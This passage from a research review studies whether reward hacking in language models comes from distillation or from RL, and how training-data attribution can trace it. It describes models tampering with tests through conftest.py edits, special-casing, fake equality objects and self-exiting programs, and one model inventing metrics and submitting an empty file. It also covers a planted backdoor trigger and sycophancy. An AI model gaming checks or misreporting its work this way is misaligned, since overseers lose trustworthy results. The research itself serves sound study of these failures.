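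A fine-tuning experiment by EleutherAI more clearly separates a model's ability to find exploits from its inclination to use them unasked. EleutherAI trained models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both found about 35% of them. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25% of the cases, while Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%.

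This experiment used demonstrations, so it is also relevant to inherited hacking. A student might learn how to cheat from a teacher's hacks without becoming much more likely to cheat, and a hack rate measured right after distillation would not reveal that knowledge.

Even the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before RL, correctly identified the three techniques as reward hacks when Hu and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions about them. It could still do so after RL under a prompt that called hacking misaligned, but when asked about its own use of the techniques, it often described them as safeguards against hacking. Recognising a hack in a list is easier than thinking of it while solving a programming problem, so prompts and documents may work largely by eliciting knowledge the model already has.

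A model can know about a hack and be willing to use it but still lack the skill to carry it out. When Hu and colleagues explicitly told an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to use the `conftest.py` hack, it rarely produced a working version without RL. After training on the documents and RL, the model used that hack more than any other. RL seems to have made it better at cheating as well as more inclined to cheat. Gemma-3-12B's hack was a single command to exit, and the model hacked about as often when it was only given the instruction as it did after training on the documents and RL.

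A trained disposition against hacking may not last either. Khursheed and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to hack on the ImpossibleBench tasks after RL on the exploitable environments. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during that RL did not reduce the hacking.

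A teacher's trace that considers a hack and rejects it, as some of GPT-4o-mini's do, might affect a student the same way these documents do, by supplying the idea without a demonstration. To compare the effects of descriptions and demonstrations, researchers could run identical RL on three copies of a model: one trained on documents describing a hack, one trained on solutions that use it, and one trained on neither. If the first two hacked equally often, the demonstrations would have added little beyond knowledge of the hack.

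### Looking for a clean baseline

The models in several of these experiments may have been trained on hacking demonstrations earlier, even though the experiments themselves supplied none. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba distilled all its smaller Qwen3 models, including those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It first trained them on answers written by larger models, then used on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher.

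The Qwen3-4B that overwrote its grader was therefore already a distilled student. Nobody has shown that its teachers' answers contained hacks, but even a rare inherited hack could have been enough for RL to reinforce. The experiment shows that developers can get a hacking model without adding hacking demonstrations of their own, but it can't show whether the model would have hacked without Alibaba's distillation. EleutherAI's negative result has the same limitation, since earlier training could also have made Qwen3 less likely to hack.

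It is less clear whether gpt-oss was distilled from another model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, describes gpt-oss's training as a combination of RL and methods informed by OpenAI's most advanced internal systems, such as o3. So gpt-oss had already been through RL before any of these experiments. Methods "informed by" o3 could mean training on o3's outputs or only reusing techniques developed for it. Until we know which, a hack that gpt-oss learns without demonstrations is weak evidence about undistilled models.

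*From Rebound to Remedy* chose its main models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, by age to avoid models already trained with RL against automatic checks. It treated Qwen3 as a family that had already had such training, and used it only to check whether the results carried over.

Choosing models by age can rule out earlier RL, but these models may still have learned from another model's outputs during pretraining or instruction tuning. The paper's claim that their hacking emerges from its own RL, and not from earlier habits, is too strong. Many rollouts already tried to rewrite the tests at the first step, so only the successful form of the hack was new.

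Researchers can also start from a base model, before instruction tuning. In their document version, Hu and colleagues did their own instruction tuning of the base models, on 50,000 conversations from which they had removed any that contained terms such as "reward hack" or the names of the techniques. This gives researchers more control over what the model has imitated. However, a search for those terms would miss an ordinary-looking program with hard-coded answers, so the model could still have learned special-casing from the remaining conversations.

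Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3 partly because its developers have published the whole training process, including checkpoints from each stage. With such a model, researchers can search the instruction data for special-cased programs, remove them, and repeat the tuning. They can also start RL from a checkpoint without instruction tuning, though it may struggle to follow the required format.

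None of these choices deals with pretraining. Recent models learn from web pages and public code, which may include programs written by earlier models and discussions of how those models cheat. Golechha and colleagues think that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data and may already have. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that text about cheating coding agents might lead a newer model to behave like them, and thought this more likely for Kimi K2.5 than for gpt-oss.

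The experiments with synthetic documents show that text about reward hacking can matter, at least when RL follows, but not that it matters at realistic levels. In Golechha and colleagues' main runs, the document stage consisted entirely of such text, which would be a tiny fraction of a real pretraining corpus. Choosing an older model reduces the problem, but older models are usually worse at programming, which could itself make them more likely to hack. A direct test would be to pretrain two small models on the same corpus, with model-written code and discussions of hacking removed for one, and then give both the same RL.

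Contamination matters less for determining whether distillation or RL made a particular student hack, because all the models in the two-by-two design share the same pretraining. The result still might not hold for a different base model.

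## Comparing released models and checkpoints from the same family

Outsiders often lack the training data and computing power to retrain a model with one stage removed. They can instead take released models that share a base but differ in later training, and test them on the same exploitable tasks. If a developer has released versions from before and after RL, the difference between their hack rates estimates what RL added. Comparing versions from before and after distillation likewise estimates what distillation added.

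Such comparisons take little compute, and they cover larger models than most retraining experiments do. But outsiders can't choose what differs between two released models. They have to infer the differences from the developers' reports, and often several things changed at once.

### Four pairs of models before and after RL

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users don't want. Two of them use LiveCodeBench problems, one set easy and one hard, with one wrong expected output among the tests. The model gets three attempts, sees the test results after each failure, and may give up. Submitting a program that passes every test, including the wrong one, counts as a hack. In a third setting, the model must summarise several articles,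 one of which is an empty file, and inventing a summary for it counts as a hack. The other five settings involve no coding. In one, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

They tested four pairs of models: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, and Olmo 3 32B Think-SFT and Olmo 3 32B Think. They describe the second model in each pair as the first one after further training, which included RL on maths and coding problems. In every pair the second model hacked more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

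The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding is consistent with the models having learned to hack coding tests in RL and continuing to do so afterwards. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the models might instead have generalised from harmless reasoning, and they couldn't check this without access to the leading commercial models' training environments. Some of the rise also reflects greater skill, because the earlier models had more trouble with complicated tasks such as data entry, and a model can't hack if it doesn't get as far as submitting its work.

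### How much Olmo hacked before RL

The Olmo pair had the smallest rise. It is the most relevant pair to inheritance because its first model, Olmo 3 Think-SFT, is a student trained on other models' reasoning traces. The second model, Olmo 3 Think, is the same student after preference training and RL. The first models in the other pairs were ordinary models without reasoning training.

A 32% rise in the hack rate during preference training and RL means the rate before those stages was already 1/1.32, or about 76%, of the final rate.

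In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) generated some of the traces by having QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each of a large set of Python problems. They kept the answers that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for chat and safety prompts. The filters they list removed flaws such as incomplete reasoning and excessive repetition, but none looked for reward hacks. QwQ-32B and R1 are also the second models in two of the other pairs, and both hacked more than their earlier counterparts. Some of Olmo's hacking may therefore have begun in its teachers' RL and reached Olmo through their traces.

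Three quarters is only an upper bound on what Olmo had inherited by that point, because pretraining and misunderstandings may each account for some of it. A model that doesn't notice that a sale is invalid looks the same as one that cheats. To subtract these, researchers would need the hack rate of a student trained on clean traces, or at least the base model's, and the four pairs include neither.

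Distillation's effect on the final model could also be larger than three quarters, because distillation can prepare a student to hack without making it hack before RL. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Countdown-Code, comparing the checkpoints before and after RL would have suggested that distillation contributed almost nothing, although the hacking depended on it.

The remaining quarter didn't necessarily come from RL either. Between the two checkpoints, Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo with direct preference optimisation (DPO) before RL. DPO trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rest. Wherever the larger model hacked and the smaller one didn't, DPO would have taught Olmo to prefer the larger model's hack.

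DPO may even have increased hacking while RL reduced it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers. DPO raised the rate, and the RL that followed lowered it on one of the two benchmarks. If hacking followed the same pattern, a 32% rise over both stages could combine a larger rise from DPO with a fall from RL. Testing the checkpoint between the two stages would show whether this happened.

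The 76% also comes mostly from non-coding tasks. Olmo's Think models had not learned to use tools, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left the data-entry setting out of their results. Two of the remaining seven settings involve coding. If Olmo's hacking in those two rose by 301%, the average for coding, only a quarter of the final rate would have been present beforehand.

### Phi-4 before and after distillation

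A different test covers the step missing from the Olmo pair, from an ordinary model to a distilled one. Researchers gave about 80 open models 250 hard Python puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Each puzzle comes with a checking function that the model can read, and the model has to write a function whose output makes the checker return True. Hard-coding a valid answer is a legitimate solution, so the hacks are forms of tampering, such as replacing a library function that the checker calls or returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

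A program searched the answers for this kind of code. It made no mistakes on 96 labelled examples, but the researchers had also used labelled examples to refine it, so it may be less accurate on new code.

Three of the models belong to Microsoft's Phi-4 family:

| Model | Further training | Hacks | Share of 2,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | None | 5 | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | SFT on o3-mini traces | 102 | 4.1% |
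| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same SFT, then RL on maths | 114 | 4.6% |

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) confirms this training history. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts, many of them maths and coding problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. It then made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by training Phi-4-reasoning with GRPO for 90 steps on about 6,000 maths problems and no coding exercises.

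Of the 109 additional hacks, 97 (89%) appeared with distillation. The other 12 could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between 102 and 114 would be about 14 even if every attempt were independent.

This is good evidence that a model can become much more likely to hack with no RL of its own after the distillation, but poor evidence about what RL on coding tests would have added. The RL stage was short and gave the model no test file to tamper with. Its reward depended on whether the final answer to a maths problem was right, with small adjustments for length, format and repetition.

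### Copied hacks or longer reasoning

It isn't clear what Phi-4 learned from o3-mini that made it hack. The traces may have contained hacks, which Phi-4 then copied. They certainly contained long reasoning, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to think of a hack by itself.

One puzzle, for example, required positive whole numbers a, b and c, and an exponent n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem rules this out. Phi-4-reasoning-plus searched for solutions with exponents from 3 to 7, recognised the theorem, and considered raising an error. Then it noted that the checker still had to return True, and defined a new kind of object with fake arithmetic that made the equation hold. The model could have reached this solution step by step without having seen a teacher do anything similar.

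Other models in the same test support this explanation. In every family the researchers compared, the reasoning version hacked more than the non-reasoning one, by a factor of 2.0 to 22.8 (median about 3.5). The factor was 11.8 for GLM-4.6, a single model whose reasoning users can switch on or off, so a difference in training can't explain its result. Reasoning alone can evidently multiply hacks more than tenfold, and it might account for much of the twentyfold rise from Phi-4 to Phi-4-reasoning.

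The effect of reasoning is less consistent elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six commercial models at low and high reasoning effort. All six hacked more overall at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model hacked less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort.

Under either explanation, Phi-4-reasoning's hacking depended on distillation by the counterfactual definition, but the remedies differ. If the model copied hacks from the traces, deleting the traces that contain them should help. If it learned to reason at length and found the hacks itself, training on clean traces of the same length would leave most of the hacking in place.

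Researchers could start to separate the two by making Phi-4-reasoning answer without its reasoning section and by prompting the original Phi-4 to reason at length. Neither test is perfect, because a prompt won't make Phi-4 reason as well as its distilled version does. Training Phi-4 on equally long traces from a teacher that doesn't hack would be a better test.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides evidence from the opposite case, a model trained by RL directly from a base model with no distillation stage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but whose post-training focused on SFT. The models worked as agents with a command line and Python on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. V3 hacked in 0.6% of evaluations and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

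In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions and found that it only looked for a model file and a report with numbers in it. R1-Zero then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file.

V3 solved 77.8% of the tasks and R1-Zero solved 81.2%, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. R1-Zero's result is therefore further evidence that a model can hack often without a distillation stage. It agrees with the RL experiments on undistilled models, which were much smaller than R1-Zero, a model with 671 billion parameters.

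However, the 13.3-point gap does not isolate the effect of RL, because R1-Zero started from the base model, not from V3, and Thaman did not test the base model. If the base model hacks in 5% of the evaluations, for example, then RL added about 9 points and V3's post-training removed more than 4. Thaman acknowledges that the whole post-training process differs between the two models and calls the comparison observational.

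V3 may also be a distilled student, because DeepSeek appears to have used an R1-type reasoning model to write part of V3's fine-tuning data. If so, the comparison is between a model with distillation and a model with RL, with no baseline that lacks both. V3's low hacking rate would then suggest that a student can learn from a reasoning model without picking up much hacking. This would be more surprising if the teacher often hacked in the data it wrote.

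Thaman used a small sample of 40 task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks per model. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, about what 2 hacks and 38 hacks in 275 evaluations each would give. That is enough to establish a large difference between these two models, but the breakdown by type of task is less reliable. With about 70 evaluations per type, a single hack would give a rate of about 1.4%, so the rates of 0.4% to 0.8% that the paper reports for V3 on all four types can't be simple shares of the evaluations.

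The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. R1-Zero hacked 23 times as often as V3 on Thaman's standard tasks. On harder versions the rates were 22.3% and 3.9%, so the ratio fell to about 6 while the difference grew from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points. On their own tasks, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that R1, a different model from R1-Zero, hacked only 56% more often than V3. Ratios can change a great deal when the starting rate is close to zero, so they are a poor basis for ranking model families.

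Thaman also tested two models that served as teachers in other studies. On the standard tasks, o3-mini, which taught Phi-4-reasoning, hacked in 7.1% of evaluations, and o4-mini, which taught the students in Countdown-Code, hacked in 8.4%. These tasks are unlike the ones for which the two models wrote traces, so we can't use these rates to estimate how many of the traces contained hacks. But they make it plausible that some of o3-mini's traces did, as some of o4-mini's did.

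### What developers report about the causes

Developers can see the traces, the RL rollouts and the rewards, so their explanations deserve more weight than an outsider's guess. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributes the model's special-casing of coding problems at least partly to RL that rewarded special-casing.

This is evidence that RL contributed to special-casing in one commercial model, and special-casing is the kind of hack that is hardest to trace from outside. The phrase "at least partly" leaves room for other causes. A developer who finds rewarded special-casing in the rollouts knows that RL reinforced it, but not where the first examples came from or how often the model would have special-cased without the reward. Finding that out would take another training run.

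The statement also doesn't imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked unusually often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest hacking rates among the commercial models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. Anthropic may have looked harder for the cause, or been more willing to publish it.

Abdin and colleagues chose a rule-based reward for their RL partly to avoid the reward hacking associated with neural reward models, though Microsoft's report does not discuss test hacking. That choice and the lack of coding problems in the RL data make it unlikely that RL taught Phi-4-reasoning-plus to tamper with Python.

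### Other differences between released models

Models from different training stages usually differ in ability, and it is hard to predict whether greater ability will increase or decrease hacking. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. But in the Python puzzle test, the models that hacked most were among the best at solving puzzles honestly, and no weak model hacked often. Both results make sense, because a model needs some skill to replace a library function without breaking its own program, but a more skilled model has less need to hack.

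Ability alone doesn't make a model hack, since Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-Coder-480B solved a fair number of the puzzles and almost never hacked. Still, researchers who compare two checkpoints should report how often each solves the tasks honestly. They could also look separately at tasks that neither checkpoint can solve, where the two have a more similar opportunity and need to hack.

A model's label may reveal little about its training history. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a reasoning trace, but it is a distilled model and so can't serve as an undistilled baseline for Olmo 3 Think. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that Instruct's training starts from Think-SFT, a checkpoint that had already learned from QwQ-32B and R1. Its developers then fine-tuned it on answers from several GPT models. A low hack rate in Olmo 3 Instruct would therefore be no evidence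 that a model without distillation doesn't hack.

The label "before RL" can also mislead, because the first model in a recent pair may already have gone through some RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* used older models to avoid this problem. When the first model has had some RL, the comparison underestimates RL's total contribution.

Small evaluations add noise. Abdin and colleagues warn that on AIME, a short maths exam, two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 percentage points. The puzzle test used far more questions, but its 2,500 attempts per model covered only 250 puzzles, so as few as eleven puzzles could account for all 102 of Phi-4-reasoning's hacks.

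Developers normally release one version of each model, which creates another source of uncertainty that more attempts wouldn't remove. A narrow confidence interval describes only how often that checkpoint hacks. A second run of the same training recipe might have produced a different rate, as happened in several of the retraining experiments, and outsiders can't estimate how different.

### Four checkpoints from one base

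A better comparison would use four released checkpoints from the same base model, one for each cell of the two-by-two design. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models come close:

| | No RL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation stage | Base | RL-Zero-Code |
| Distillation stage | Think-SFT | Think |

RL-Zero-Code is the base model after RL on coding problems, without SFT or DPO. If it hacked about as often as Think, distillation would not be necessary for the hacking. If Think-SFT already hacked as often as Think and the two models in the top row rarely hacked, inheritance would be the more likely source. High rates in Think alone would suggest an interaction between distillation and RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists 13 checkpoints of this size, including a second RL-Zero-Code that trained for more steps. Researchers could use the second version to check whether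 a low rate in the first only means that its RL stopped too early.

No published study seems to have measured reward hacking in all four. The closest is *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, which measured unsafe answers in twelve of these models. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts. The rate was higher after RL from the base (39.2% for the RL-Zero maths model) and lower after distillation (13.8% for Think-SFT). The SFT data included safety examples, so these results are weak evidence about reward hacking, but they confirm that the checkpoints can behave very differently on the same test.

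The Olmo comparison would also be flawed, because the base model was trained partly on teacher data. Late in pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues added reasoning traces from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini because these improved the model's maths and coding. They used Python programs to check some of the traces for correct answers. Since o4-mini is the teacher that hacked without being asked in Countdown-Code, RL-Zero-Code could have inherited hacks before its RL began.

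The two RL stages also differ. Think's RL covered maths, coding, instruction following and general chat, while RL-Zero-Code's covered only coding. Think was also trained with DPO. For one experiment, Ettinger and colleagues trained a version with SFT and RL but no DPO. That version would suit the bottom-right cell better, but it is not among the 13 listed checkpoints. The base model may also struggle to follow the instructions in a hacking test, so a hacking rate near zero could reflect incompetence.

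A more serious problem is that Olmo's RL may have offered few opportunities to hack coding tests. The models wrote a program and a separate cloud service ran the tests on it, so editing a test file would probably not have increased a model's reward. Special-casing would have helped only when a model could see or guess the test inputs. Low hacking rates in RL-Zero-Code and Think might mean only that the tests were hard to exploit. In that case, the low rates would not show what RL on exploitable tests does to a distilled student.

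Because the weights, data and training code are public, outsiders could turn the comparison of released checkpoints into an experiment. They could run the same RL on exploitable tests from both Base and Think-SFT, with a control run from each in which the loophole is closed. Golechha and colleagues have already taught Olmo 3 7B to hack in RL, so suitable environments exist. The experiment would still need repeated runs, but the most expensive stages, pretraining and distillation, are already done.

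## Tracing hacks to individual training examples

Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage hacking rose, but not which examples raised it. Developers who have kept their teacher traces and RL rollouts can look for those examples with training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. They could score every trace and rollout, then see which set contains the highest scores. But existing methods work better on fixed datasets than on rollouts, so this comparison tends to be biased towards concluding that the hacking was inherited.

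### Retraining without an example

Researchers judge attribution methods against leave-out retraining, in which they remove an example, retrain the model and measure how the behaviour changes. This applies the counterfactual definition of inheritance to a single trace instead of a whole stage.

Retraining without each of the 15,599 filtered traces in Countdown-Code, one at a time, would take 15,599 rounds of SFT and RL, plus repeats to average out chance. The results could also be misleading. Deleting all of the roughly 190 hacks stopped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from hacking, but deleting only one would leave the others to teach the same trick. Each hack might then appear to have no effect, even though together they caused nearly all the hacking.

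Researchers usually remove a group of examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing a random group of the same size. They can use attribution methods to choose the group with little compute, then use the retraining comparison to test that choice.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. It needs a measure of the behaviour, B(θ), that varies smoothly with the model's parameters θ. The hack rate doesn't vary smoothly, because it depends on which programs the model happens to write and whether they pass. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining a behaviour by the probabilities of certain actions in a fixed set of situations, which requires no new attempts. For special-casing, B could be the average log-probability that the student gives to a fixed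 set of special-cased programs.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula for a training example z in SFT:

Influence(z) = −∇B(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. The inverse of H converts a small increase in z's weight into the parameter shift that returns the loss to a minimum, and ∇B converts that shift into a change in behaviour. If the score is positive, more weight on z should strengthen the behaviour. Removing one of N examples changes its weight by −1/N, so the predicted effect of deletion is −Influence(z)/N.

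For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in weight is tiny. SFT satisfies these assumptions only roughly. RL satisfies them less well because the student keeps generating new data, so there is no fixed dataset whose loss the final model minimises.

### Gradient similarity

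Gradient similarity avoids H by considering single training steps. A step of size η on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), which changes B by about −η∇B(θ)·∇L(z, θ). TracIn, a widely used version, adds up these estimates over checkpoints saved during training:

TracIn(z) = −Σₖ ηₖ ∇B(θₖ)·∇L(z, θₖ)

An example scores highly if training on it pushed the parameters in a direction that strengthens the behaviour, but it can also score highly just because the push was large. Suppose a model has two parameters and the behaviour depends only on the first. If one trace pushes the parameters by (2, 0) and another by (3, 10), the second gets the higher score, 3 against 2, although most of its push doesn't affect the behaviour. Some methods therefore use the cosine of the angle between the push and the direction that strengthens the behaviour, which ignores the size of the push. The cosine is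 1 for the first trace and 0.29 for the second.

For a teacher trace, L is the ordinary SFT loss, so the score depends on whether making the trace more probable also makes special-casing more probable. For RL, Rachum and colleagues describe a method from 2025 that replaces L with the loss of PPO, an RL algorithm closely related to GRPO. In GRPO, ignoring clipping and any KL term, a rollout's score at one step is

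η × advantage × ∇B(θ)·∇log p_θ(rollout)

A special-cased program therefore scores zero if every rollout in its group passes. If it fails while other rollouts pass, its score may be negative, because RL made the program less likely.

These scores measure each update's direct effect but not its effect on the student's later rollouts, through which a rare hack becomes common. Similarly, a teacher trace's score over the SFT checkpoints estimates only its effect on the student before RL, when the distilled students in Countdown-Code rarely hacked.

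### Probe-based attribution

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) uses the model's internal activations instead of gradients. The paper studies OLMo 2 7B, which learned an unwanted behaviour during DPO. The model refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

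They ran a harmful response and a refusal to the same prompt through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted one average from the other. They then averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get a vector for the behaviour. For each training pair, they computed a similar vector by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's. A pair's score was the cosine between its vector and the behaviour's vector.

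They then removed the highest-scoring pairs and repeated the DPO. Without any removal, the model gave harmful responses to 7.63% of the test prompts. Removal had these effects:

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Model judge of toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
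| Activation probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.66%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so choosing the right pairs explains only part of the drop.

Retraining confirms that the probe found influential pairs. The comparison between methods is less certain, because the reported intervals, about half a point or less, account only for the choice of test prompts. Removing random pairs gave rates that differed by 1.5 points, which suggests that results vary substantially between training runs. The judge also did well with only 3,000 removals. When the harmful examples look harmful, reading them may work about as well as attribution, though the probe cost only $30, compared with $500.

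Xiao and Aranguri also traced the behaviour to the 20 models that wrote the responses. When they removed every pair from the four models most over-represented among the top 3,000, the rate fell to 2.33%. A similar analysis could help identify which of several teachers passed on a hack.

The method would need some adaptation for special-casing, because neither SFT nor RL data come as preferred and rejected pairs. For SFT, researchers could subtract the activations for the student's own answer from those for the teacher's trace. For RL, they could compare a passing rollout with a failing one from the same group. Xiao and Aranguri note that their method is untested on SFT and on RL from human feedback.

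### A planted behaviour in SFT data

The best result for gradient similarity comes from *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, in which Li and colleagues planted a behaviour in SFT data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which contained a trigger and were paired with a wrong answer. Other examples had the same trigger in a different context with the right answer, so searching for the trigger alone would also have found harmless examples. After training, the attack succeeded on 80.9% of the relevant prompts.

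TracIn ranked most of the poisoned examples near the top when B was the model's raw score for the wrong answer. Removing the highest-ranked 10% of the training set and retraining cut the success rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing the poisoned examples directly. Three other gradient methods, GradSim, TRAK and LESS, missed most of the poisoned examples, and removing the examples they ranked highest left the success rate near its original level.

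TracIn's success also depended on the choice of B. AUPRC, which measures how well a ranking puts the poisoned examples first, was 0.872 with the answer's score as B. It fell to 0.481 with the loss over the whole response, and to 0.104 with the loss over the explanation, which was no better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUPRC was 0.464 even with the answer's score as B.

In a related test, some training examples had wrong answers and others had mismatched explanations. Measures based on the answer found the wrong answers, but measures based on the explanation were better at finding the mismatched explanations. This suggests that a score based on special-cased code could miss traces that pass on reward hacking through their reasoning about the tests, so researchers should score code and reasoning separately.

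Special-casing may be harder to trace than this backdoor. About a tenth of the backdoor's training set was poisoned, judging from a random ranking's AUPRC of 0.105, compared with 1.2% contamination in Countdown-Code. The backdoor also had a single answer token to target, whereas special-cased programs vary from problem to problem.

### Scores that fail to predict deletion

Luo and colleagues obtained much weaker results when they used influence functions to find which SFT examples taught a model to decline unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest influence scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then retrained the models with these examples deleted or counted twice, keeping the data order fixed.

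The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Varying the weight didn't produce a consistent dose-response pattern either. But rewriting the responses in the same examples to encourage or discourage declining did change the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores had identified prompts where a new response could have a large effect, but they didn't reliably predict how the original responses had affected the model.

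Researchers studying inheritance could make the same mistake. Suppose they replace the top-scoring traces with honest solutions and the student stops special-casing. The old traces may have caused the hacking, or the new ones may have taught the student to resist it. Deleting the same traces without replacing them would help distinguish these explanations. Deletion probably worked better on the backdoor because a limited set of similar examples had introduced it, while many kinds of example can teach a model to decline questions.

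In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a behaviour spread even more widely through the data. When a user objected to a correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model abandoned it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. In half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B had written all the preferred responses and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%.

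The choice of teachers clearly mattered, but Blank and colleagues found no examples in which the preferred response gave in to a mistaken user. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with the probe-based method barely reduced the sycophancy. This is less surprising given that training on a random 75,000 of the 125,000 pairs written by the two Qwen3 models matched the effect of the whole DPO dataset. Their version of the probe also used activations from the models before and after DPO, while Xiao and Aranguri got better results using only the model before DPO.

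This example comes from DPO, and SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of the increase. A tendency to hack could still spread through SFT traces in this way, including traces that look clean. Every trace would then get a low score even though distillation caused the hacking, and only a comparison with another teacher would show that the student inherited it.

### A planted behaviour in RL

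*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) contains the most careful test for RL and introduces an evaluation toolkit called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model first learned the association through 200 steps of SFT on ten examples, then went through 1,000 steps of GRPO, or about 16,000 rollouts. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus by containing QZXBT. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause that attribution should find.

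Leave-out retraining confirmed that the boosted rollouts mattered, though in an earlier version of the experiment where the bonus was available throughout training. Removing them lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds. Removing an equal number of other rollouts changed nothing. In the first run, about 65% of the prompts still produced the word without the boosted rollouts. Nautiyal attributes this to the SFT examples, which a search of only the rollouts would have missed.

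The main targeted attribution methods identified boosted rollouts about as accurately as a control that used no information about the behaviour. Nautiyal took as many top-ranked rollouts as there were boosted ones and counted how many had been boosted. The targeted methods were right 38% to 42% of the time, against about 9% by chance. The control, which ranked training steps by the size of their gradient, was right 39% to 42% of the time and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

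Gradient size works as a predictor because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and the bonus creates such differences. The methods were finding the steps in which the model learned something. Among rollouts from those steps, every method, including random choice, was within about 3 points of chance. They could hardly have done better, because Nautiyal recorded only one gradient for all the rollouts in a step.

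Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, using new responses generated from the checkpoint at step 100 because the training logs didn't contain the original text. The measure was AUC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a response containing QZXBT above one from the same group that doesn't contain it. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

By this point, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by fluency, meaning the average log-probability of their tokens, did at least as well as any of the gradient methods compared on the same responses. For seed 2, fluency scored 0.724 and the best targeted method scored 0.669. A high score for a hacking rollout could similarly mean only that hacking has become the student's usual way of answering.

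After adjusting for fluency, the results differed between seeds:

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts producing QZXBT after training | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| AUC from gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
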